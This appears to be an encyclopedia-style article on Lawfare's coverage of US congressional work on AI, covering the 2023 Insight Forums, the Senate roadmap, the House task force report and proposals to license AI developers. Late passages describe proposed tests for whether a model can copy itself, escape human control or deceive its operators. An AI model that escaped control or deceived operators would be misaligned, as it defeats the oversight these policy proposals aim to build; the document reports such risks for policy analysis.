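# Lawfare's coverage of AI legislation and hearings in the US Congress

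## Lawfare, and how Congress began work on AI in 2023

Lawfare is an American non-profit publication on law and national security. Since 2023, its editors, outside contributors and podcast guests have followed attempts by the US Congress to legislate on artificial intelligence (AI). They have covered closed meetings between senators and experts, a policy report from each chamber, proposals to license AI developers, and bills that would override state AI laws.

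Benjamin Wittes, a former editorial writer for the Washington Post, started Lawfare in 2010 with the law professors Jack Goldsmith of Harvard and Robert Chesney of the University of Texas, according to Small Wars Journal's profile of *Lawfare*. Lawfare now has an in-house team of editors and correspondents, and its regular contributors include serving and former officials, practising lawyers, academics and journalists. Everything on the site is free to read. The Lawfare Institute, a tax-exempt non-profit, publishes it in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

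Lawfare's *Editorial Guidelines* call for articles of 1,500 to 3,000 words that center on legal or policy analysis, link to sources and treat opposing views fairly. The editors almost never run opinion pieces. Authors may use AI for research or help with drafting, but Lawfare does not accept articles written mainly by AI. Authors sign their articles, keep the copyright and often disagree with one another, so an argument in Lawfare represents its author's view.

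The company Goat Rodeo co-produces most of the podcasts. The most relevant one here is Scaling Laws, a later venture with the University of Texas School of Law. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2025) announced it in *Lawfare Presents* on 2 July 2025. Its hosts, Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, are also the two editors most closely associated with Lawfare's work on Congress and AI. Rozenshtein is Lawfare's research director, teaches law at the University of Minnesota and once worked in the national security division of the Justice Department. In 2024 Frazier taught at St. Thomas University College of Law and was a Tarbell Fellow at Lawfare. Lawfare's *Masthead* lists Jakub Kraus in that fellowship. Frazier then moved to the University of Texas, where he directs a programme on AI and law, and by February 2026 he was also a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies.

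A search found no Lawfare articles or podcasts from 2023 devoted to the Senate's first steps on AI. Lawfare's account of that year comes mainly from *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 24 May 2024), which covers the period in a few paragraphs. The detail has to come from Senate documents and from reporters who covered the events.

### How Congress handles a subject like AI

A bill becomes law when the House and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it. Before the full chamber votes, a bill normally goes through a committee that covers its subject. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee handles much of technology policy, Judiciary handles copyright, Rules handles federal elections, and Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs handles how agencies buy and use software. A single AI model can raise questions for all four. Frazier writes that senators set up a separate working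 group on AI because committees often lack the flexibility to handle a subject that crosses their boundaries.

The Senate also needs more than a bare majority to pass most bills, because senators can prolong debate and ending it usually takes 60 of 100 votes. Democrats and their independent allies held 51 seats in 2023, so an AI bill that all of them supported would still have needed nine Republican votes. The main exception is reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but is meant for taxing and spending.

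Frameworks, discussion drafts and introduced bills are easy to confuse. A framework sets out aims and contains no legal text. A discussion draft is the text of a bill that its sponsors release for comment before formally introducing it. One example from October 2023 is the NO FAKES Act, on unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. The film studios' trade association was still negotiating changes to it with the sponsors' staff that November, according to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running record on the news site Tech Policy Press. An introduced bill has a sponsor and a number and can go to a vote. If Congress has not passed it when the two-year term ends, it lapses and someone must introduce it again.

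Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, but Congress can choose whether a statute sets a minimum that states may exceed or forbids states to have their own rules. By May 2024, as Frazier noted, California had banned certain uses of AI in the run-up to elections. A federal election law with a broad preemption clause could override that ban, even if the federal rule were weaker.

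### The SAFE Innovation framework

Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate majority, presented his plan on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He called it the SAFE Innovation framework. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and explainability, and innovation is the fifth aim. He meant each word to cover a lot, as the transcript shows (CSIS, 2023).

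Security covered foreign adversaries and criminals who might misuse AI, and the jobs of American workers. Accountability included companies that track children or exploit people with addictions, racial bias in hiring, and payment for artists and writers whose work others use. Foundations referred to democratic institutions, above all elections, where Schumer expected convincing fake footage of candidates as early as 2024. He thought explainability was the hardest aim to achieve. Users should be able to learn, in simple terms, why a system gave one answer and not another. Schumer conceded that even experts often cannot tell, and he did not want to force companies to reveal their algorithms, which are valuable intellectual property. He proposed requiring companies to develop a way to explain their systems' answers, and asking them and outside experts to work out how.

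Schumer called innovation the "North Star" of the plan and treated safety as a condition for it, arguing that if the public thinks AI is unsafe, development will slow or stop. Treating innovation and safety as aligned goals made the framework easy to support, but it also postponed the hard choices. Schumer asked how much Washington should spend and how to balance open AI systems against private ones, but he did not answer either question. A commentary in Law360 pointed out that the framework came with no legislative text.

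The second half of the speech was about procedure. At an ordinary hearing, witnesses read opening statements and each senator then has five minutes for questions, often on unrelated points. Schumer said that Congress could not reach the right policies that way, and that AI would have changed by the time Congress acted. Congress also had no long record of past AI laws to build on, as it does in health care or defence. He wanted developers, critics, union leaders and security experts to argue around one table until they found some agreement, and he hoped to do "years of work in a matter of months". Committees would still hold hearings and write the bills. Asked for a timetable, he said months rather than years.

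### The nine AI Insight Forums

Schumer ran the forums with the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. The four senators made up the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. Before the forums, which took place between September and December 2023, they arranged briefings for their colleagues, including the first classified briefing on AI for all senators. The guest counts below come from Miller's lists.

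| Date (2023) | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening session | 22 |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
| 1 November | "High impact" uses, such as finance and health | 16 |
| 8 November | Democracy and elections | 18 |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
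| 6 December | Long-term risk and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
| 6 December | National security | 21 |

That makes 165 places, though a few people, such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, came twice. The mix of guests varied by session. About 60 per cent of those at the opening session were well-known figures from large technology companies, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Five of the fifteen guests at the workforce session came from unions. The national security session included two civil liberties groups, one union and 18 other guests, most of them from technology and defence.

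Each guest at the opening session spoke for three minutes, and Schumer and Rounds then led a discussion, Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*. Every guest raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, but they disagreed about what that role should be, which set the pattern for the forums. Some wanted licences for AI developers, which the senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had just proposed, and the head of IBM opposed them. "No consensus emerged yet," Schumer told reporters, according to Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023). The show of hands therefore proves little, since supporters of a new licensing agency and supporters of a research budget could both answer yes. Schmidt suggested a research budget of $32 billion,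 and the same figure appeared in the working group's report the next year.

Schumer opened the session on long-term risk, one of the nine, by asking all seventeen guests for their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities they gave to a catastrophic and to a good outcome from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities. Each had thirty seconds or less to answer. The first hour then dealt with risks and the second with ways to reduce them. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI, gave a figure in the double digits. He told Miller that the exact number hardly mattered, because any figure in that range was unacceptable.

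Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, declined to answer the question. He thought doom depends on what people decide to do, so forecasting it like the weather misses the point. He also noticed that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial stake in AI companies. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at a technology policy think tank, considered the risk comparable to other unproven dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole in a particle accelerator. Okezue Bell, president of the group Fidutam, said much of the argument was about whether general intelligence should be the main worry when discrimination and disinformation were already happening and might grow into something larger.

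Some guests would have liked more time on solutions. Russell said that someone who already knows how to solve the problem is entitled to doubt the danger, but that nobody in the room claimed to know how, and many still said there was no risk.

Senators' attendance fell as the series went on. More than 65 came to the opening session. Apart from the four hosts, only two attended any part of the session on long-term risk, and five attended any part of the one on national security.

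### The dispute over closed doors

Neither the press nor the public could attend the forums. Frazier wrote in Lawfare that some senators, including Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, doubted whether the forums were inclusive, transparent and open enough, and whether they had achieved their goals of narrowing the Senate's focus and building support for early action. He did not say whether he agreed.

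Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making laws and asked why the press could not come in. She also objected that senators had to sit and listen: "All of the senators are sitting there, and ask no questions" (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*). Hawley, a Missouri Republican, stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech".

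According to Confino, Schumer defended the format by saying that the subject is so technical that senators need specialists to explain it. He also likened it to the process behind the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funded American semiconductor manufacturing. This is a better reason for inviting specialists than for meeting in private. A better argument for privacy is that it lets people speak candidly, and there is some evidence for this. People at the November session on high-impact uses told Miller that guests spoke more freely than at a hearing, although one result was a notable amount of airtime for the head of Clearview AI, a controversial facial recognition company. Before the forums began, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser who later attended the session on innovation, told VentureBeat that people can be more direct in private but that nobody is accountable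 for what they say.

Senators had to keep quiet for reasons other than candour. Schumer had complained about five-minute questions in his June speech, and giving 60 senators five minutes each would have taken five hours. Young added that the format kept the committees "in the driver's seat" when it came to writing laws, so senators could still question the same executives at ordinary hearings. The Senate held three public hearings on AI that same week. But Warren's point, as the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* explained, was about holding the companies to account. An executive who has already briefed most of the Senate in private has less reason to accept an invitation to testify.

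In June, Schumer had promised "an open process." In context, he seems to have meant open to many kinds of people, and the later forums did better at this than the first. After the opening session he said that future forums might admit the public, but all nine stayed private. His office published written statements. For the session on long-term risk, its *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists fifteen of the seventeen guests. What people said in the discussion itself is known mostly from what they later told reporters, so an outsider cannot check Russell's remark about who answered zero and what they owned.

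### Later events

- **15 May 2024:** The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group publishes the Senate roadmap, its report on AI policy.
- **17 December 2024:** The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence publishes the House task force report.
- **July 2025:** The Senate rejects the moratorium, a proposal to bar states from enforcing AI-specific laws for a set number of years.
- **4 June 2026:** Representatives Obernolte and Trahan release the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft.

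## The case for studying first and regulating sector by sector

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's roadmap and the much longer House task force report came out seven months apart in 2024, and neither was a bill. Both groups thought Congress should keep learning, fund research and legislate piece by piece, while existing laws continued to apply. Sectoral regulation means leaving AI rules to the agencies that already oversee each field. For example, a bank that discriminates among borrowers breaks the law whether a clerk or a computer model makes the decision, and a financial regulator is already responsible for catching it.

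### Money and rules in the Senate roadmap

Frazier went through the roadmap in Lawfare nine days after its release, without taking a position on its contents. The roadmap's most concrete proposal is to raise federal spending on non-defence AI to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, with emergency appropriations to fill the gap until then. The senators took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Eric Schmidt had chaired, which probably explains why he suggested the same sum at the opening forum. The House task force later put federal investment in AI research and development for 2023 at $2.9 billion, about an eleventh as much, although the two figures may not cover the same activities.

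The money would support research at several agencies, parts of the CHIPS and Science Act that Congress had not fully funded, and a national pool of computing power and data for researchers. Some would go to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025. Defence projects were on a separate list that gave no total.

The senators were more cautious about testing before deployment. They only encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that fell short of industry standards. They asked committees to work out what circumstances would justify requiring such tests. A committee that followed this advice would have criteria for a rule but would still have to decide whether to write one.

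Any such rule also needs a way to identify the AI systems it covers. Guests at the forums had proposed several criteria, including a system's technical size, such as the amount of computation used to train it, and what people use it for. The senators preferred to go by capabilities, meaning what a system can do. Size is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger, since a small specialised model may be dangerous while a large one is harmless. Measuring capabilities avoids that problem but depends on having good tests.

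Melissa Hopkins, a health security policy adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, welcomed this choice in an email to Lawfare. She expected rules aimed at "the specific capabilities of certain types of systems" to leave most work in AI and biotechnology unburdened, and preferred them to rules based on stand-ins such as computing power. Frazier's article does not mention that the senators also told committees to explore "proxy metrics" for the time being where tests cannot yet measure a capability directly. An early law might therefore have used the stand-ins that Hopkins hoped to avoid.

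The senators' advice on liability was even looser. They said it was hard to divide responsibility between AI companies and their users when products act with varying degrees of autonomy, and asked committees to consider whether the law needed new or clearer standards. Hopkins thought this was a missed opportunity. She wanted Congress to consider clarifying who is liable for models with certain biological capabilities, because the uncertainty may be holding back innovation. It is hard for a developer to judge whether a product is worth releasing if it can't tell whether a court would blame it for a customer's misuse. One remedy would be a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it has taken specified precautions.

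Hopkins was "really encouraged" that the roadmap covered export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which sensitive technologies need permission for export, and the senators wanted it to manage AI-related technology proactively. They asked committees to study security mechanisms built into advanced chips and to develop a framework for when, if ever, to control exports of powerful AI systems. They went further in a passage that Frazier's summary omits, asking committees to work out when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, using approaches like the Energy Department's rules for secret nuclear information.

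### The complaint that the roadmap lacked detail

Industry liked the roadmap better than civil society did. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, welcomed it as a guide to more consistent regulation. The advocacy groups Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Public Knowledge questioned its emphasis on innovation over safety. Cody Venzke of the ACLU said it paid too little attention to civil rights, and Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge found its analysis of competition and oversight insufficient. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had attended the forum on innovation, expressed "disappointment and sadness". According to Frazier, many felt that the document was "woefully light on details", which was surprising after so much work.

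Schumer replied that the senators had intended the roadmap to inform committees, not to produce legislation itself. He said the committees might then "come out with bipartisan legislation" that could pass before the end of the year, but Congress did not meet that timetable.

The roadmap is in fact quite detailed in places. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group backed all or part of six pending bills:

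- the CREATE AI Act, to establish the national pool of computing power and data
- the Future of AI Innovation Act and the AI Grand Challenges Act, as models for prize-style research competitions
- a bill to collect statistics on automation and jobs
- a bill to let small businesses spend certain government-backed loans on software
- one section of a bill ordering a study of gaps in financial regulation.

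All of these provisions fund, measure or study something. On rules that would bind AI companies, the senators mostly asked committees to "consider", "explore" or "evaluate whether there is a need". The clearest exception is their support for a strong federal data privacy law. They also asked committees to consider banning the use of AI for social scoring.

Schumer's reply answers only part of the complaint. It explains why the roadmap contains no bill text. It doesn't explain why the senators named bills and a dollar figure for research but gave committees little more on liability than the question they already faced. The most likely reason is that the four senators, two from each party, listed what they could agree on. They described the roadmap as a set of "areas of consensus".

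In May, Frazier called the roadmap "a crucial step", but by December he described it on a podcast as about eight pages without "a ton of substance". The policy text fills sixteen pages, though many of its items are one sentence long.

### The House task force

That podcast, *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI's Report* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024), gave Lawfare's audience an early reading of the House report on 20 December. Thierer, the guest, is a senior fellow at R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, and had testified to the task force. Lawfare's written guide, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025), came two months later and is mostly summary. Bertina Kudrin was a second-year law student at New York University, and Kristina Lorch was studying for a joint degree in law and public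 affairs at the University of Virginia and Princeton. Omid Ghaffari-Tabrizi was Google's head of US federal civilian policy. Google has an obvious interest in AI rules, but the article discloses his job and includes the task force's reference to Google's alleged use of Gmail and Google Docs data to train AI.

Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries each appointed twelve of the task force's 24 members, drawing on the committees most concerned with AI. *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), from the Office of Hakeem Jeffries, lists members ranging from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on the left to conservatives such as Michael Cloud. Two Californians led the group, the Republican Jay Obernolte as chair and the Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chair. Thierer said that Obernolte was the only member of Congress with a degree in artificial intelligence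 and had built a successful video game business. The task force met behind closed doors, as the Senate's forums did, and some sessions lasted several hours, which left time for debate.

Descriptions of the report differ on its size. Both Lawfare pieces give 273 pages and 85 recommendations. Iyer and Hendrix's *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (2024) and the trade publication Government Technology give 253 pages and 89 recommendations. The Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) also gives 89 recommendations. Iyer and Hendrix quote that number from the task force's own description of the report, so it is the correct one. Both page counts could be correct if one includes separately numbered front matter.

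The fifteen chapters cover the following subjects, as Kudrin and colleagues summarise them.

| Chapter | A main finding or recommendation |
|---|---|
| Government use | Agencies should disclose more about their AI systems and hire more experts |
| Federal preemption of state law | Congress should commission a study |
| Data privacy | Privacy laws should apply generally and not single out one technology |
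| National security | Congress should oversee military AI, and the Defense Department should train its staff |
| Research, development and standards | The government should keep funding research and support better evaluation of AI |
| Civil rights and civil liberties | People should stay involved in significant decisions |
| Education and workforce | Schools should teach AI literacy |
| Intellectual property | Much is before the courts, so Congress should clarify how current law applies |
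| Content authenticity | Policy should focus on demonstrable harms from synthetic media |
| Open and closed systems | The evidence does not yet justify restricting open models |
| Energy usage and data centres | AI strains power grids but could also help run them |
| Small business | Small firms need help with AI skills and lighter compliance burdens |
| Agriculture | Cost, poor connectivity and a lack of technical skills slow adoption |
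| Healthcare | Inconsistent data standards hold back useful tools |
| Financial services | Regulators need more expertise, and consumer protections should stay |

The sectoral approach is clearest in the civil rights chapter. An AI system can discriminate because its training data are skewed, incomplete or unrepresentative of the people it is used to assess. The task force wanted agencies to understand how this happens, and the regulator in each field to have the knowledge and resources to deal with it. It also called for transparency towards the people AI systems affect, and for technical standards to reduce bias.

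Open models are harder to fit into this scheme. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who has them can run the model. Publishing them helps researchers and smaller companies, but also criminals and foreign rivals, and can worsen existing harms such as AI-generated images of child abuse. The task force found limited evidence for restrictions, recommended further study of dangerous capabilities, including chemical and biological ones, and left room for restrictions later. Waiting is riskier with open models because a company can change or shut down a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded.

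As Kudrin and colleagues describe it, the national security chapter is largely about the armed forces. It covers the Defense Department's experiments with logistics and autonomous vehicles, and the need for AI that works in contested territory. It also warns that China has overtaken the United States in AI patent applications, journal publications and citations. Thierer noticed that the report had little on export controls or limits on computing power, and thought it was ambiguous on AI safety in general.

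### What the Lawfare authors expected Congress to do

Kudrin and colleagues ended with five forecasts for the next year or two. They expected new technical training programs, and thought Congress might fund more education in science and engineering so that employers could fill AI jobs. Congress might also spend more on energy projects connected with AI, they thought, since both parties care about energy independence and jobs. On privacy, they argued that uniform national rules would help companies and protect people's control over their data. On national security, they said Congress would keep focusing on technology transfers to adversaries and on building offensive and defensive AI.

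The wording makes most of these forecasts hard to score. "May" allows for either result, and even a few hearings on China would count as Congress continuing to focus on the subject. The passage on privacy lists the benefits of a national law without predicting that one would pass. The article also says it was unclear whether the report would influence Congress, given the incoming Trump administration's preference for light regulation.

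They thought Donald Trump might keep Joe Biden's executive order of 14 January 2025 on data centres, because it aimed at growth and matched much of the bipartisan report. Trump revoked it that July in his own order on data centre permits.

### Thierer's case for flexibility

Thierer liked the report mainly for its general approach. He counted more than twenty uses of "flexible" or "flexibility" and saw a return to the way Washington had handled the internet since the 1990s. That is about one use every twelve pages in a report of some 250 pages, so the count alone is weak evidence. Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024) is stronger evidence, since it also identified regulation by sector and incremental policymaking as the report's two key philosophies.

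Thierer began with the principle, which he credited to Obernolte, that lawmakers should focus more on what an AI system does in the world than on how it works inside, because nobody can reliably find every possible harm in advance by examining a model. They should then ask whether a problem is new. Governments have regulated cars for a century, and driverless cars are still cars. The Food and Drug Administration has dealt with computerised medicine for 15 to 20 years. Thierer accepted that sexual deepfakes made without a person's consent may be different enough to need new law. The task force made asking whether a problem is new one of its guiding principles, which it called "AI issue novelty".

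As evidence, Thierer compared the United States with the European Union, which has regulated digital technology more heavily since the 1990s. He said that 19 of the world's 25 largest digital companies by market value are American and only one is European. He called this a natural experiment, but it is a weak one because the two economies also differ in their access to venture capital, their languages and the size of their early technology industries. A count of large companies cannot separate the effects of these differences from those of regulation.

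Business groups shared his enthusiasm. In *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said the findings closely matched its own call for a "sector-specific, risk-based approach". But the report is less one-sided than Thierer's reading suggests. Its demands to keep a person involved in important decisions and to tell people how a system affects them are about process, and they apply before anyone has proved harm.

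Such demands make sense because a regulator that acts on outcomes must first find out what those outcomes are. This also supports the civil rights groups' criticism of the Senate roadmap. Someone rejected by a hiring program may never learn that software made the choice, and cannot see how it treated other applicants. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group admitted that "black box" systems make it hard to tell whether companies are obeying existing law, and said that regulators must be able to get the information they need to enforce it. Getting that information usually requires examining how the system works, or at least the records its owner has kept.

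### A lender's model and a model that could help make a weapon

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan. Federal law already forbids lenders from discriminating by race or sex and requires them to give rejected applicants specific reasons. If the bank's model rejects too many qualified applicants from one group, a regulator can investigate and order the bank to change its practice and compensate the people it harmed. A new AI agency would mostly duplicate this work.

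The remaining gaps are fairly small. Bank examiners may not know how to check a complex model, which is why the House task force wanted regulators to have more expertise. The bank may also have bought the model from a developer that is not a lender and will not explain how it works. The senators' proposed study of gaps in financial regulation could address that problem, as could clearer liability rules for developers.

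Suppose a company builds a general-purpose model that helps students with chemistry but could also help someone make a biological weapon. Several agencies can each handle part of the problem. The Commerce Department can control exports, the Energy Department protects nuclear secrets, and NIST can develop tests. Prosecutors can charge a person who tries to build the weapon. But because the developer is not a bank, a drug company or an arms manufacturer, no existing regulator is clearly responsible for deciding whether it may release the model to the American public.

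The delay between harm and response also matters more in this case, because a bank can repay applicants after an investigation, but a regulator cannot undo a biological attack. In the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, Frazier put a similar argument to Thierer, that even a very unlikely risk may deserve attention if it could end humanity. Thierer answered that such fears were hypothetical and had "no basis in reality". That answer addresses how likely the danger was in 2024, but not what Congress should do if tests later show that a model has the dangerous capability.

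Sectoral regulation still leaves room for new laws. Under the task force's principle, a truly new capability can justify one, and the narrow rules Hopkins prefers for particular biological capabilities would not restrict the chemistry tutor until it failed a specific test. Someone would still need to run that test and have the power to act on a bad result. The senators asked committees to study when testing should be compulsory but did not say which agency should be able to stop a release.

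## The case for licensing AI developers

Licensing would settle in advance who can stop a release. A developer would need the government's permission before building or releasing certain models, and the licensing agency could refuse or revoke it. Senators heard this idea at a public hearing four months before the first AI Insight Forum.

### The hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI. Richard Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a capability threshold.

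When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses for specifics, Altman proposed a new agency that could grant and withdraw licences, tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by independent experts. One test would check whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Altman preferred to base the threshold for licensing on capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents, rather than on computing power. The Senate roadmap later did the same. Start-ups, researchers and open-source developers working below the threshold would face lighter rules. Altman said licensing was meant for much more powerful systems than those of 2023, so his plan would probably not have covered GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

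Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, was the senator most in favour of licensing. He compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody can simply decide to build, and wanted an agency that could put an AI company out of business by revoking its licence. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, made the same comparison and had concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology by itself. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii was open to licensing but could not picture a scheme that would cover so vast a technology. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" any new agency that lacked money and scientists.

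Montgomery disagreed with Altman about what the government should regulate. IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. The House task force later took a similar sectoral approach. When Graham asked whether AI needed its own agency, Montgomery said, "I don't think so." She accepted that some tools might need a licence, and later told Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency.

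Hirono saw the difficulty with IBM's position. General-purpose models are hard to sort by use, because a person can ask the same model for a joke or for help with election fraud. This is the best argument for licensing developers, because the developer controls the model before anyone uses it.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

In September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley released a one-page framework for a US AI law. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations like facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control the quality and use of its data, and report harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants and might share enforcement with state attorneys general. Its staff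 would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

Hawley had told the hearing that industries usually end up controlling their regulators, and he preferred to "just let people sue you". The framework combined regulation with lawsuits. The oversight body and the victims could both act against a company whose model invaded privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harm that courts recognise. Congress would also clarify that AI is not covered by Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. Graham compared Section 230 to letting someone sue the person who wrote a slander but not the owner of the billboard that displayed it. This protection fits chatbots poorly because, as Marcus pointed out, they generate content instead of reproducing someone else's.

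Besides licensing, the senators' framework included export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would disclose essential information about training data, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data needed to evaluate models. Users would have a right to know when they are dealing with AI, and providers would have to watermark deepfakes or otherwise disclose them. People affected by high-risk decisions could ask for human review. The framework would also strictly limit generative AI involving children.

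The senators' one-page text does not specify how sophisticated a model must be to need a licence, where in government the oversight body would sit, how large the penalties would be or how the rules would apply to openly released models. Companies would have to test their models, but the senators did not say what result would justify refusing a licence. If the body had to license every company with the right procedures, it could not stop a well-organised developer from building a dangerous model.

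A search found no Lawfare article that analyses the framework directly. Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, mentioned it in one sentence of an article that addressed several of the same gaps.

### Smith's proposal

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) began with the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors left. Smith took this as a sign that AI companies cannot be left to regulate themselves. The episode shows that a board's formal power over a chief executive may count for little in practice, but not that OpenAI was about to release anything dangerous. Smith's other reason for licensing was that liability applies only after harm has occurred, which may be too late if the harm is severe.

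Smith divided the making of a frontier model into three stages: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. Under the fullest version of his scheme, Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, would need a licence for its data centres. OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. Congress could instead require a single licence for the whole process, or license only deployment and make approval depend on how the company had trained the model. He thought that rules on deployment alone would miss some risks, since another country could steal a model from a poorly secured data centre before its release.

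Licence holders would have to guard against hackers and disloyal employees, and protect the model's weights. They would test for dangerous capabilities during training, before release and afterwards. They would also monitor what users ask and how the model responds, because Smith expected new problems to appear in many models once they were in use.

Testing is the weakest part of the plan. Smith wanted companies to show that a model would behave safely, but he also wrote that the science of AI evaluation is "very much in its infancy". He concluded that the government should invest in better tests. Until it had them, a regulator would have to approve or reject models on poor evidence.

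The article's title mentions "legal considerations", but the article covers no constitutional or statutory obstacles to licensing and includes no practices from other licensed industries. Comparisons with such industries came up at the 2023 hearing, where Marcus wanted developers to make a safety case, as drug companies do for the Food and Drug Administration, and have outside scientists check it. Drug companies have an easier task, though, because they test a fixed product for a stated use, while a general-purpose model has no single use to test.

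Smith found no existing agency clearly suited to licensing AI developers. The Commerce Department was already setting up AI testing, while the Energy Department had national laboratories and powerful computers. Congress could also create a new agency. Whichever agency became the regulator, he thought speed might be its most important quality.

### Objections to licensing

Adam Thierer, speaking on the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, attacked the 2023 hearing and complained that supporters of licensing "never unpacked it for us". This is unfair to Altman, who had described a threshold, tests and audits. Smith had also explained the idea at length in Lawfare eleven months before the podcast. Thierer also recalled a senator saying that AI should be presumed to want to kill us. Kennedy had in fact asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology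 to kill people. He had also asked them to assume that Congress might damage AI by regulating what it did not understand, which is close to Thierer's own view.

Thierer called the dangers hypothetical when he criticized the wider debate on AI safety and SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024. His objection applies equally to licensing, which Altman himself justified by citing systems that did not yet exist. For cyberattacks, the objection is now out of date. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's Mythos 5 model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Human extinction is still a forecast, but the case for a licensing law would not have to depend on it.

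Thierer also said that rules like California's would devastate open-source developers. Altman's threshold would protect those with small models. Smith's monitoring condition would effectively ban companies from publishing the weights of a frontier model, since nobody can monitor every downloaded copy. An American licence would also have little effect on models published abroad. Dick Durbin, then chair of the Judiciary Committee, raised this problem in 2023. By June 2026, Chinese developers were releasing open-weight models that rivalled Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

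Supporters and opponents of licensing both worry that large companies would capture the regulator. Marcus warned of rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it", and Altman agreed that a small company might not manage a burden that OpenAI could. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the Blumenthal-Hawley framework as "a strong and positive step", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*. A large company's approval is a reason to check who could afford to comply, though it doesn't prove that a rule is bad. A high threshold would spare small companies the full cost of a licence only until they tried to compete at the frontier. Conflict-of-interest rules deal with regulators who hope for a job in industry, but not with Blumenthal's concern that the companies would have most of the experts.

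Hawley proposed lawsuits instead, which would avoid a central regulator that companies could capture. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley thought the threat of a $100 billion suit would change a company's behaviour well before any verdict. That is plausible for harms that a victim can trace to a particular model.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill on 29 September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Energy Department could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by resolution.

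The department would have 90 days to set up a partly classified testing programme to estimate how likely each system is to escape human control, deceive its operators, help an adversary build weapons or cause other serious harm. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. A developer that did not comply could not release its system, openly or otherwise, and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation.

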